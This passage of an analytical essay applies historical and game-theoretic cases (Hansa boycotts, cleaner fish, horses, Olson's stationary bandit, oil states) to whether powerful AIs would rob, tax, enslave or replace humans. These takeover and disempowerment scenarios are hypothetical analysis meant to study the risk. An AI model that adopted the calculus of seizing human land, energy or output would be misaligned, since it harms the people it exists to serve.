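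In the following decades the German towns learned to punish their own members, for example by excluding Bremen's merchants from their offices abroad when Bremen refused to join a boycott of Norway. A boycott by the Germans alone, from 1307 to 1309, was then enough to make Bruges keep its agreements. When the German towns imposed another in 1358, Bruges offered privileges to Cologne, but Cologne refused to break the boycott. The penalty for doing so would have been permanent exclusion from the Hansa, the league of German towns. Bruges came to terms in 1360.

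Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, dispute part of this account, arguing that guilds had to restrict their membership but didn't need a way to punish members who broke a boycott. In both accounts, merchants protected themselves by acting together.

Even a coordinated boycott could fail. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, seized the goods of many Genoese traders, and Genoa banned trade with the city. Four years later the ruler promised compensation and good treatment. The traders returned, but they were robbed and many were killed. Organised merchants also protected only themselves. Once its members were secure, the Hansa used its power to crush rival groups of traders.

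Rulers nevertheless often gave foreign merchants the right to organise. Organised merchants could punish a ruler more easily, so they would believe his promises. A ruler had this reason to let them organise only if he wanted their trade.

### Cleaner fish

The cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, eats parasites off other fish, called clients, but often prefers to eat their mucus, which harms them. About 15% of client species hunt fish of the cleaner's size. The rest can't exploit the cleaner in return, though they can swim away. Johnstone and Bshary (2002), in *From parasitism to mutualism*, argue that cooperation can persist even when only one side can cheat.

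Bshary and Noë (2003), in *Biological Markets*, report that cleaners cheat predatory clients far less often than harmless ones, whether or not the client could go to another cleaner. The ability to retaliate therefore protected clients from cheating more than the ability to leave did. Clients with a choice of cleaners do get faster service. When a client with a choice and one without arrived together, the cleaner served the one with a choice first in 65 of 66 cases.

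Cleaners also behave better when other clients are watching. Bshary and Noë found that cleaners cooperated more when these bystanders could visit another cleaner than when they could not.

Bshary and Grutter tested both sides of this in aquariums. They let client fish watch one cleaner feeding from a model client and another that mostly ignored its model. In each of two years, 14 clients spent significantly more than half their time near the first cleaner. The clients presumably had no interest in the model's welfare and used its treatment as a sign of how the cleaner would treat them.

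Bshary and Grutter gave cleaner fish plastic plates in place of clients. The plates carried fish flakes and prawn, which cleaners prefer. Twelve cleaners lost both plates if they ate prawn from the first, much as a cleaner might lose a watching client by biting the current one. For another 12, eating prawn removed only the plate it came from. The first group ate only flakes from the first plate in a median of 7 trials out of 20, against 1.5 in the second group. Doing so in all 20 trials would have got them the most food, so they learned imperfectly. The experiment shows that cleaners can learn restraint when cheating one partner loses them another. Because plates can't watch, it doesn't show that cleaners know they have an audience, let alone that they care about clients.

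A few cleaner fish seem to exploit the clients that watch them. On a reef in Egypt, five cleaners often bit large clients. In about half of their visits from small clients, they only stroked the client with their fins, which brings the cleaner no food. They bit other clients after these visits more often than chance would predict, so the stroking apparently served to advertise the cleaner to them.

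Cleaners can also face punishment from other cleaners. Practical Fishkeeping's *Pairs of Cleaner wrasse provide better service* reports that when a male and a female work together, the male regularly chases the female if she bites a client. The male is larger, and he probably has his own reason to object, since he loses a meal if the client flees.

### What the observers must know, mind and control

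Third parties protect a victim by adding to the stronger party's exposure, r. They can do so only if they learn what happened, mind how that particular victim was treated, and control something the stronger party wants. The expected penalty is roughly

q × m × L

where q is the chance that they learn of the act, m the chance that they respond to it, and L what their response costs the stronger party. If any of the three is zero, so is the penalty.

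The landowner gains 5 by evicting the beekeeper once he has his machine. If his neighbours' business is worth 20 to him, and there is an 80% chance that they hear about the eviction and a 50% chance that they then shun him, the expected penalty is 8 and he lets her stay. If they care little about beekeepers and the chance of shunning is 10%, the expected penalty falls to 1.6 and he evicts her. If he sells his fruit elsewhere and the neighbours' business is worth only 2, he evicts her even if they are certain to hear and shun him.

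### Would powerful AIs punish one another for harming humans?

Suppose several AIs are each far stronger than humanity, and one of them, A, could take what humans have. Humans can't make A pay for this, but another AI, B, might be able to, by refusing to deal with A or by siding with its rivals. (Whether A might also fear observers it can't see is a separate question.)

B's best self-interested reason to respond is that A's conduct predicts how A would treat B. B may not always be A's equal, so it would like to know how A behaves toward parties that A neither needs nor fears. A's treatment of humans is much better evidence of this than its good behaviour toward equals, which may come only from need or fear. If enough AIs reasoned this way, A would have an instrumental reason to treat humans well even if no AI cared about them.

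However, A may treat the weak and the strong differently, and B may know it. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares an AI that does this to a used-car salesman who is honest with mechanics and cheats everyone else. The essay predicts that an AI would keep deals with those who can tell deal-keepers from deal-breakers, which humans can't do by examining an AI. It also notes that Europeans broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist, though some Europeans mostly kept theirs.

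How much B learns depends on how common it thinks this selective kind of AI is. Suppose B then sees A rob humans:

| Kind of AI | Selective kind rare: before | After | Selective kind common: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spares anyone weaker | 60% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Robs anyone it safely can | 30% | 75% | 10% | 14% |
| Robs humans, keeps faith with AIs | 10% | 25% | 60% | 86% |

In the first case, the chance that A is a danger to B rises from 30% to 75%, and B should be alarmed. In the second, it rises from 10% to 14%, and B may well keep trading. The second case usually applies when A harms animals. Nobody refuses to lend a farmer money because he slaughters pigs. It also seems to apply to the Italians in Bruges, since they kept trading there while the city cheated the Germans.

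B might not need a track record. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove, by examining the other's code, that the other will cooperate with it. Two superintelligences that could inspect each other like this would learn little more from how either had treated humans. This objection is strong if such inspection is possible, but weaker while AIs can't inspect each other and have to judge by past conduct.

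B could also have reasons unrelated to prediction. It might want something from humans that A's attack would destroy, just as a male cleaner fish loses a client when his partner drives it off. Or it might care about humans. One caring AI could then protect them from several indifferent ones, as long as the others needed its cooperation or feared its power. In that case, humans would still depend on terminal concern, but not every powerful AI would need to have it.

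A could try to buy B off with a share of what it took, as Bruges tried with Cologne. But Cologne had a lasting stake in the Hansa and risked a severe penalty, while an AI indifferent to humans would lose nothing by accepting unless a law among AIs also covered humans. The prediction argument therefore protects humans most when the AIs can't read one another and none of them knows which will end up weakest. An AI confident that it would remain the strongest would have little reason to worry about how A treats the weak.

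## Comparative advantage and what it assumes

An AI that fears nobody might still want to trade with humans. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo set out a theorem that seems to imply that even the least productive party will have something worth trading. In his example, Portugal needed fewer hours of work than England to make either cloth or wine, yet both countries could consume more if they specialised and traded.

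AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong uses a more lopsided example in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*. His table gives the energy, in joules, that a human and an AI each need to make a hamburger or a cat video.

| | Hamburger | Cat video | Hamburgers forgone per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| AI | 5 | 20 | 4 |

The AI is far better at both jobs, but the energy it uses to make one video could make four hamburgers. The energy the human uses to make a video could make only one, so economists say that the human has a *comparative advantage* in videos. Both are better off if they trade each video for between one and four hamburgers. If they trade one video for two hamburgers, the human uses 10,000 joules to make the video instead of 20,000 to make the hamburgers, and the AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers instead of 20 to make the video.

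### Trading and taking

The AI therefore saves 10 joules per video by trading. Even if it bargained the human down to one hamburger, it would save only 15. If it took the 10,000 joules she spends on the video, it could make 500 videos itself.

In the terms used for the landowner and the beekeeper, the AI's need (n) is 10 and what it can take (t) is 10,000. If she can't retaliate, the AI spares her only when its concern for her is worth more than 9,990 joules to it. The theorem guarantees that n is above zero whenever the two parties' relative costs differ, but it puts no limit on t.

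Armstrong imagines that the human can make 100 videos a day and that the universe will last only one day. He calculates that the AI would try to seize her energy even with a one-in-50,000 chance of success. That chance of getting a million joules is worth 20 joules, or one video, so his figure is right only if the AI loses almost nothing by trying. If the attempt also ended the day's trade, the AI would give up 1,000 joules and would need a chance better than one in 1,000. Armstrong adds that the AI would accept even worse odds if the future were longer, but not if the attempt ends trade for good, because a longer future increases the value of the trade in the same proportion as the value of seizing her energy. A more efficient AI would accept worse odds whether or not the attempt ended trade.

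### What has to be true

The theorem applies only if neither party can take the other's resources without payment. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that Ricardo's countries are better off trading than they would be on their own, and that this comparison makes sense only if each can choose to be left alone. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still have each country make what it is comparatively best at, because that produces the most, but he could keep all the output.

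Trading must also use little energy. Ten joules is about enough to lift a one-kilogram bag one metre. If the AI uses more than that to agree the deal, check the video and deliver the hamburgers, it does better to make its own video.

The theorem also assumes that the stronger party couldn't make better use of the weaker party's inputs. In the simplest version, labour is the only input and can't move between countries. But the AI could make 2,000 hamburgers with the human's 10,000 joules of energy. If her property is secure, the AI could trade her 1,000 hamburgers for that energy and still gain 5,000 joules, and she would do much better than she would by filming cats. If her property isn't secure, the AI has a reason to rob her, because it would then gain all 10,000 joules.

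Finally, comparative advantage assumes that both parties will continue to exist. In an essay on whether superintelligences would leave Earth alone, Yudkowsky objects that the arithmetic takes everyone's continued labour for granted. It leaves out the resources needed to keep the worker alive.

### Wages below subsistence

Suppose the human no longer owns any energy and has to buy it. The AI will give her at most 20 joules for a video, because it can make one itself with that much. She needs 10,000 joules to make one. She starves even though she still has a comparative advantage in making videos.

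Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the general point that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, including one too low to buy food. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. Barnett starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

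L is the number of workers, K the stock of machines and buildings, W the amount of land, and A the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker. If AGI can do every job, building more of it has the same effect as adding workers. If L and K both grow by a factor of k while W stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by k⁻ᶜ. With c at 0.1, a thousandfold increase in L and K halves the wage unless A doubles.

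Barnett thinks technology may well advance that fast for many years. He doubts it can do so forever, since even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy would push wages down. Before the Industrial Revolution, starvation set a floor under wages, because a fall below subsistence reduced the number of workers. AGIs that need less energy than a human would remove that floor, because they could go on working at wages too low for people to survive on. Barnett guesses there is a one-in-three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance that they do within 100.

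He does not conclude that people would starve, since they could live on dividends, welfare or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), whose company Mechanize works on automation, expect most people to become much richer as their wages collapse, because they would also earn income from investments. These people would be in the position of the human who sells her energy for 1,000 hamburgers. She depends entirely on the AI, or someone stronger, respecting her ownership of the energy.

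### Horses

Horses are the usual example of workers whose labour stopped paying for their keep. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a report for the US Department of Agriculture, gives these figures:

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Share of those leaving farms that went for animal food |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | almost 26 million | not given |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 6% |
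| 1950 | 7.8 million | 39% |
| 1956 | 3.9 million | 49% |
| 1958 | 3.3 million | 48% |

The last column counts only slaughter in federally inspected plants, mostly for dog and cat food. Over roughly the same period, the number of tractors on American farms rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to census figures in Southeast AgNet (2026). Csorba cites a study from the South in which replacing mules with a tractor cut the operating cost per acre by up to half for some jobs.

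Horses kept something like a comparative advantage to the end. In 1956 farmers still used them for light work, and horse-drawn planters covered about 12% of the acreage sown with corn and cotton planters. But about two-thirds of the farms that still used work animals did so on fewer than ten days that year, and farmers had to feed their horses every day.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that horses never traded with their owners and could not opt out. Their case doesn't refute Ricardo's theorem, because the theorem's assumptions didn't hold. One important difference between people and horses is that a person can own the machine that replaces her.

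### The case that human work keeps its value

Barnett concedes that, despite long-standing fears about automation, wages have risen over two centuries of mechanisation and lasting mass unemployment has not followed. But he argues that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people others to move to, whereas AGI could do the new tasks as well.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on the AI company Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, accepts that AGI could do every task but finds that total wages need not fall. His argument depends on computing power being finite. Suppose the computing power needed to replicate a nurse's day of work could otherwise produce $200 worth of goods. No employer will pay her more than $200 a day, since computers could do the job for that. But competing employers will bid her wage up to about $200, because hiring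 her frees the computers to produce those goods.

Restrepo divides work into bottlenecks, such as producing energy, without which the economy can't keep growing, and supplementary work, such as hospitality, which can stay at the same level while everything else grows. Computers eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may be left entirely to people because computing power has better uses, but that work pays less than it would cost to automate, since otherwise someone would automate it.

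To argue that total wages don't fall, he imagines moving a representative one per cent of workers to a zone without AGI, where they produce exactly what they would have produced before it. A competitive economy already allocates workers to maximise total output, so the move can't raise it. These workers must therefore already produce, and earn, at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it. This holds for workers as a group, but some could still lose badly.

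Restrepo acknowledges that the argument breaks down if production also needs another scarce input, such as land, because the zone would have to outbid the AGI economy for it. In Barnett's formula, Restrepo's main case amounts to setting c to zero. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, wages and rents together would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor." That is a fair reply for an economy where courts enforce ownership, but a party that can take the land doesn't need to pay rent for it.

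The model is also a problem for the hope that usefulness will keep humans safe. The nurse earns the highest wage the model allows when her wage equals the cost of replacing her with a computer. At that wage, her employer gains nothing by employing her instead of the computer, so nobody needs her. In the landowner's terms, n is zero. Restrepo reaches much the same conclusion for humanity as a whole, writing that if half of us stopped working, "we would not be missed." He cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and up to 10⁵⁴ for all computers in the long run. Ten billion brains at the top of that range would supply about one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

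The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss the paper in the podcast *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, but it changed their views little. Benzell's estimate of the chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than today rose from 70% to 71%, and Fradkin remained agnostic because he thinks the outcome depends on the transition. They also suggest that the paper formalises an older argument about whether humans could trade with ants.

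### Trading with ants

People who doubt that AIs would trade with humans often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that this isn't because ants are weak or useless, since they could clean pipes, chase off other insects, mend cracks and watch for smoke inside walls. She estimates that a million ants could live on about $3 worth of sugar a day, and that for $5 they could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. We can't get most of these services by force, because all we can do to ants is kill them and take their crumbs.

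Grace thinks we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it, and they may lack the memory to keep a bargain. In the theorem's terms, transaction costs are too high. Both sides would benefit if we could tell ants even "go over there and we won't kill you." Since AIs can talk to us, she thinks comparing us to ants fails on the most important point.

Communication isn't enough for trade, though. A farmer could make a horse understand what he wanted, but he controlled it with reins rather than trading with it. If ants could understand us, we might command them too. Paying ants to leave the house is a special case because we would be paying them to stop being a nuisance, and we would do so only while it was cheaper than poison.

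Yudkowsky's objection would hold even if communication were perfect. A buyer trades for something only if no other way of getting it takes fewer resources, and he sees no reason to expect humans to turn a given amount of sunlight into more of what a superintelligence wants than it could itself. If a machine can do everything a human does with fewer resources, trading with humans wastes the difference. For example, people would understand an offer of food for pedalling a generator, and some would accept it, but burning the food would probably produce more power.

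Grace partly concedes this. Ants can do things humans can't, such as crawl into a crack, while AIs may eventually do everything humans do. At that point, she writes, we would be less useful to AIs than ants could be to us if we could talk to them. She replies that AIs could become very powerful well before they can do everything, and that humans might keep many niche uses in the meantime. That is plausible, but it would protect humans only temporarily, and in the model of repeated play, cooperation can break down early if the stronger party expects to stop needing the weaker one soon.

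### Did colonists trade or take?

Yudkowsky also cites the European settlement of America, where the labour of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more to the colonists than their land. Some who make this comparison add that colonists hardly traded with Native Americans, which critics call plainly wrong. The critics point to the trade in furs and deerskins, large purchases of land, and the use of wampum (shell beads) as legal currency in Massachusetts for a time.

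Both sides have a point, but about different periods. Anderson and McChesney's *Raid or Trade?* (1994) examines when the two peoples settled land disputes by treaty and when by battle. According to a summary by the International Center for Law & Economics, treaties were frequent and battles rare from the founding of the United States until about 1830, after which war became the usual method. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, and that battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. It quotes the journalist John Tierney, who blames the change on the standing army the United States established during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias.

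Counting treaties as trade probably makes the colonists look better than they were. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concludes that the US government used its military superiority to lower the prices it paid for Indian land. Similarly, the human in Armstrong's example would normally refuse less than one hamburger for a video, but she might accept half of one if the AI threatened to take her energy if she refused.

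What the colonists wanted also mattered. Traders relied on Native hunters for furs and deerskins, so driving the hunters away meant losing their suppliers, while settlers who drove them away got the land.

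## What restrains a stronger party that could simply take

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that even an AI strong enough to rob humans at will would usually leave them something. He imagines a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc, which the AI can buy or steal. Thompson then weakens the humans' position in steps and asks each time whether stealing everything is still the AI's best choice.

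He ranks the payoffs without giving them values, so the numbers below are only examples that fit his rankings.

| What protects humans | What the AI gets | When the AI holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Unpunished theft 100, trade 10, punished theft −30 | Punishing the theft costs humans less than putting up with it |
| Flight to rival AIs | Theft 100 once and 20 a round afterwards; skimming 60 a round; trade 10 a round | δ is at least 0.5 |
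| The AI's interest in future output | Theft 100 once and 20 a round afterwards; taxing 60 a round; trade 10 a round | δ is at least 0.5 |
| Payment in advance | Theft from full stores 100, trade 10, ignoring humans 5, theft from near-empty stores 2 | δ is at least 0.5 |

### Punishment and flight

At first, human governments can still punish the AI, for instance by fining it or limiting its electricity. If it steals zinc, they can accept the loss or pay to recover the zinc and punish the theft. They will punish only if that costs them less than the loss. The AI can work this out beforehand, so it trades if the threat is credible and steals if it isn't. Humans do best when the AI trades, whatever punishment costs.

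Thompson accepts that humanity might rationally tolerate some thefts, as societies tolerate some crime. An AI that can choose how much to steal could exploit this tolerance. If humans would lose 50 by punishing it, it can take 49 and expect them to do nothing. Humans who foresaw a long series of such thefts would have reason to punish the first one even at a loss, but Thompson's first case has only one round.

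Next, the AI becomes too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each able to rob only the humans in its own area. Humans who lose everything to one AI can move part of their zinc production to another's area and never come back. The local AI can prevent this by skimming, which means taking little enough that they stay. With the numbers in the table, stealing gains it an extra 40 now and costs it 40 in every later round, so skimming is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. In general, δ must be at least

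(theft now − skimming) / (theft now − later takings)

which has the same form as the condition for cooperating with a Grim player. The AI never trades, because skimming brings in more. Humans would rather trade than lose a share, but they prefer losing a share to fleeing, and fleeing to staying with an AI that takes everything.

The threat to flee is credible only if some rival would take less than everything. Thompson suggests that a rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent. But a benevolent rival would have terminal concern for others, and Thompson's argument is meant to work without it.

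Humans must also be able to leave with something worth having. The economist Peter Leeson (2007), in *Trading with Bandits*, points out that a boycott works when the weaker party can move and the stronger can't, as with medieval merchants and the cities they visited. If only the stronger party can move, it can come and take what it wants. Humans can't move a zinc mine, and an AI can probably move more easily than a human population.

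### The stationary bandit

Thompson's third case removes the rivals. He borrows its logic from the economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), which tries to explain why people might prefer a permanent thief to a passing one. In the 1920s the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his subjects heavily, but he also suppressed bandits and defeated the army of a large roving band. Most people in his territory apparently much preferred him to the roving band.

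Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, so his victims soon stop producing much. A "stationary bandit" who controls a territory can take a share every year. If his victims expect to keep the rest, they will produce more for him to tax, so he will also protect them from other thieves.

Suppose people produce 100(1 − t) a round when the ruler takes a share t of their output. His revenue is then 100t(1 − t). He gets 24 at a tax rate of 40%, when they produce 60, and also at 60%, when they produce only 40. He gets the most at 50%, when they produce 50 and he takes 25. With a δ of 0.9, 25 a round is worth 250. Taking everything once gets him at most 100, which is what people produce when they expect no tax. If they would produce nothing afterwards, he does at least as well by taxing them at 50% every round as long as his δ is at least 0.75.

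The same self-interest leads the stationary bandit to spend money on his subjects. He gets half of any extra output, so he will pay for roads and courts up to the point where another unit of spending adds only two units to output. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, unlike a wolf hunting elk. But he also taxes as much as he profitably can, and Olson notes that a ruler's appetite isn't limited to what he can eat or wear, since he can always want another palace or a larger army.

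Thompson thinks a monopolist AI would tax humans and might even limit its own powers to encourage them to produce more. Olson warns, however, that nobody can fully trust an absolute ruler's promises, because no independent judge can enforce them. Thompson also argues that an AI that owned humans as slaves would feed them, educate them and give them medical care if doing so increased what it could extract, and that it would avoid torture that reduced their output.

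This restraint depends on a long horizon. According to Olson, a ruler who expects to last only a year will seize any asset worth more than a year's tax on it, repudiate his debts and debase the currency. Thompson replies that a superintelligence would probably be very patient, since it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But an AI with no natural lifespan could still expect a rival or a newer system to displace it soon, and it would then have the same incentives as a ruler with a year left.

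### Payment for goods that don't exist yet

In the last case the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims to the same humans. Thompson adapts this case from Leeson's study of late nineteenth-century west central Africa. Caravans travelled inland to get ivory, beeswax and rubber for export. They controlled the supply of guns, the villages were usually unprotected, and villagers had little hope of catching a caravan that robbed them, so a caravan could often take whatever it found.

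Villagers responded by keeping very little to steal. They left the rubber and wax in the forest and collected them only after a trader had paid. Traders usually paid in goods such as alcohol, tobacco and cloth, which the villagers used up quickly, so the traders couldn't take the payment back. Once a trader had paid, the villagers owed him goods, so he also had a reason to keep them alive and to stop other caravans from robbing them.

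In Leeson's model, a trader pays in advance if

δ > (payoff from staying home) / (payoff from trade)

because he has to wait for the goods. Some villages held much of their wealth in livestock or slaves, which they couldn't hide in the forest, so an impatient caravan might still rob them. Leeson argues that such villages charged traders a fee before dealing with them. Traders patient enough to prefer trade would pay it, and this partly made up for what the villages lost to the others.

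Leeson relies on the reports of about 20 European travellers, who repeatedly describe trade on credit. One thought villagers would gather hardly anything unless they were paid in advance. That fits Leeson's theory, but hunters and gatherers who needed supplies for a long trip might also have asked for an advance from a trader they had no reason to fear.

Thompson replaces the caravans with an AI. If humans stock up on zinc, the AI will steal it. If they make only enough for themselves, the AI gets 2 by robbing them, 5 by ignoring them and 10 by paying in advance for more. It has to wait for that zinc, so it pays if its discount factor δ is at least 0.5 and otherwise ignores them. Thompson says that humanity's position gets worse with each of his cases, yet successful payment in advance gives humans the same payoff as ordinary trade. That payoff seems too high for humans dealing with an AI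 that has no competitors. Leeson notes that a monopoly caravan could have paid villagers barely more than they would have had without trading.

The model also limits the AI to theft, trade and indifference, which leaves out forcing people to work by threatening to hurt them, as slave-owners do. Leeson's own evidence shows that this omission matters. Reports rarely mention credit in the first half of the nineteenth century but often do in the second, after Angola's slave trade was abolished in 1836. Leeson takes this as a sign that credit did little to restrain traders who wanted slaves. Villagers could keep rubber from traders by leaving it in the forest, but they had no similar way to protect themselves from capture. Even a trader who used credit took ten men and ten goats from a chief who couldn't repay him. An AI that wanted human beings themselves, or the land and energy they live on,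 would be in the slave trader's position.

### When machines yield more

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But flight, taxation and payment in advance restrain the AI only because it wants what humans produce. Suppose the AI can clear the taxpayers in the earlier example off their land and run machines there that yield 40 a round after all costs. At a δ of 0.9, the machines are worth 400 to the AI, compared with 250 from taxing people. A more patient AI would make the same choice, because it would get 40 instead of 25 in every round.

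A more patient AI can even be worse for the humans. Suppose the machines cost 200 to install. At a δ of 0.9, they are worth a net 200, which is less than the taxes, so the AI does better to keep taxing people. At a δ of 0.95, the machines are worth a net 600 and the taxes only 500, so it replaces the people. An AI with the long horizon that Thompson finds reassuring therefore has more reason to pay for a replacement.

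The worst outcome therefore requires only that humans cannot punish the AI and that it has a better use for what they live on. Refusing to work would then no longer hurt the AI, and fleeing would help it, because it would not have to remove them.

Concern for the people could still save them. If the AI gives their welfare, measured by the income they keep, a weight λ of 0.375, its best tax rate is 20%. People then produce 80, pay 16 and keep 64, which the AI values at 16 + 0.375 × 64 = 40, the same as the machines yield. If λ is any larger, the AI keeps the people and taxes them less.

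Thompson's defence, in a footnote, is that humans would keep a comparative advantage in producing zinc because a superintelligence has better uses for its computing power. This would hold in the example if running the machines used computing power worth more than 15 a round elsewhere. Otherwise the AI is better off taking the land, just as Armstrong's AI is better off taking the human's energy.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans. He expects it to have little reason to rob them, though it might harm them in passing, for example by polluting. Humans could then pay it to stop, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But an AI that can make everything humans make would accept payment only in something scarce, such as land, and it could take that without stopping the harm.

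An AI might hold back because it doesn't want everything. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans starts from a "jungle" economy in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker, at no loss to themselves. If the AI is best off with less than the total resources, some will be left for humans. According to Thompson's summary, Gans also argues that an AI might not seize everything because it would have to delegate the job to other AIs that it might not be able to control. Thompson sets this aside by assuming an AI strong enough to control its agents. Neither restraint requires humans to be useful, but the first fails if the AI can always use more.

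### Rulers who live on oil

If Olson is right, rulers whose income barely depends on their subjects' work should have less reason to satisfy them than rulers who live on taxes do. Political scientists have tested a version of this prediction in countries with oil. Political Violence at a Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) sums up the idea as "no taxation, no representation", meaning that rulers with oil money depend less on citizens for revenue, so citizens lose a means of demanding a say in government. Ross's *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015) counts hundreds of studies of this "political resource curse" since 2001.

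Haber and Menaldo disputed the claim that resource wealth keeps countries authoritarian in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that earlier studies covered too short a period and mistook other lasting differences between countries for the effects of oil. They used data going back to 1800 and statistical methods that allowed for such differences, and found no systematic tendency of this kind.

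Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that Haber and Menaldo were right about the years before the 1970s. As late as 1949, only four countries produced significant amounts of oil. Outside the West, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments nationalised the industry, mainly in the 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries democratised at more than twice the oil producers' rate. Ranjit Lall later reached the same conclusion using a statistical method for filling in missing data.

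This is better evidence for Olson's mechanism than a simple link between oil and dictatorship would be. Oil affected politics once rulers got the money from it, as we would expect if their independence from taxpayers were the cause.

The effect also seems to weaken as oil production declines. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries became more democratic over this period anyway, but relative to the trend among these oil producers, the gain was still about 9 points on a 100-point scale after 15 years. Government revenue fell after the peak, while protests increased and elections became more competitive. Andersen and colleagues can't rule out that something else changed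 at the same time, but they found no sign of a shift before production peaked.

The resource curse isn't universal. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined the results of earlier studies and found that oil was associated with less democracy, but the association varied considerably by region and institutions. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) reports that a huge oil discovery did not fundamentally transform Guyana's politics in the way the theory predicts.

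These studies measure how much political power people have, not whether their rulers let them live. Rulers of oil states often keep taxes low and public spending high to dampen demands for democracy, and they pay their soldiers well to suppress the demands that remain. They do this because they still fear their subjects and need their soldiers. A party that neither feared its subjects nor needed soldiers would not have this reason to spend anything on them. Oil rulers are also human, and some may care about their people.

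### When governments and companies stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans could lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because voters and customers can make demands, and partly because governments and companies need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over those roles, that need disappears, and voting and consumer choice also become weaker means of control. For example, a general strike forces a government to listen by cutting off its tax revenue, but a government that runs on AI may not have to. The change is hard to resist because companies and countries that keep relying on people may lose to competitors that don't.

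In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare income from AI to income from oil. Governments have invested in schools and health partly because educated, healthy people produce more. Drago and Laine argue that those who get their income from AI will lose that incentive, just as rulers with oil income did. The stronger party here is a government or company rather than a superintelligence with its own goals, so the danger would remain even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

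AI could make the resource curse worse than oil has, because it could replace soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, while oil money can only pay them. But AI may be harder for a government to capture than oil, which comes from a few places and requires large-scale production. Andersen and Ross found no strong curse while foreign companies were taking most of the profits, so the curse may depend on who receives the income. If many people owned AI systems that made them more productive, a ruler would have to tax them to live on that income. Drago and Laine recommend spreading the technology in this way, strengthening democratic institutions, and guarding against catastrophic uses of AI so that governments have less reason to centralise control of it.

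Spreading AI helps only if people still add something to what their systems produce, or if they can stop someone stronger from taking the systems. Otherwise they are in much the same position as the owner of the 10,000 joules. Institutions might protect them for longer. Norway was a democracy well before it found oil and has remained one, so a government can receive a large income from something other than its citizens' work and still answer to them. But most Norwegian adults work and pay taxes, and the state needs them to run its hospitals and serve in its army. Norway is therefore weak evidence of how long a constitution would protect people whose work and obedience their government no longer needed.

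## Agreements made while power is shifting

People who want a law or treaty to protect them after they lose power have to make it beforehand, while the other side still has a reason to agree. Once power has shifted, the other side may have no reason to keep it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) examines this problem among states. War harms both sides, so both would do better to agree beforehand on how to divide what they would fight over. One of the paper's explanations for why they sometimes fight anyway is that a state that will be stronger later can't bind itself now to keep the agreement.

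Suppose A and B divide something worth 1 in each round. With a δ of 0.9, all the rounds together are worth 10. Either side can start a fight, which reduces each side's payoff by 1, and the winner keeps everything from then on. B's chance of winning is 50% now but will be 10% from the next round on.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits, a later fight will be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so A can keep everything from the next round on and B will accept it. A can offer B at most the whole of the present round, which is worth 1, so B fights now.

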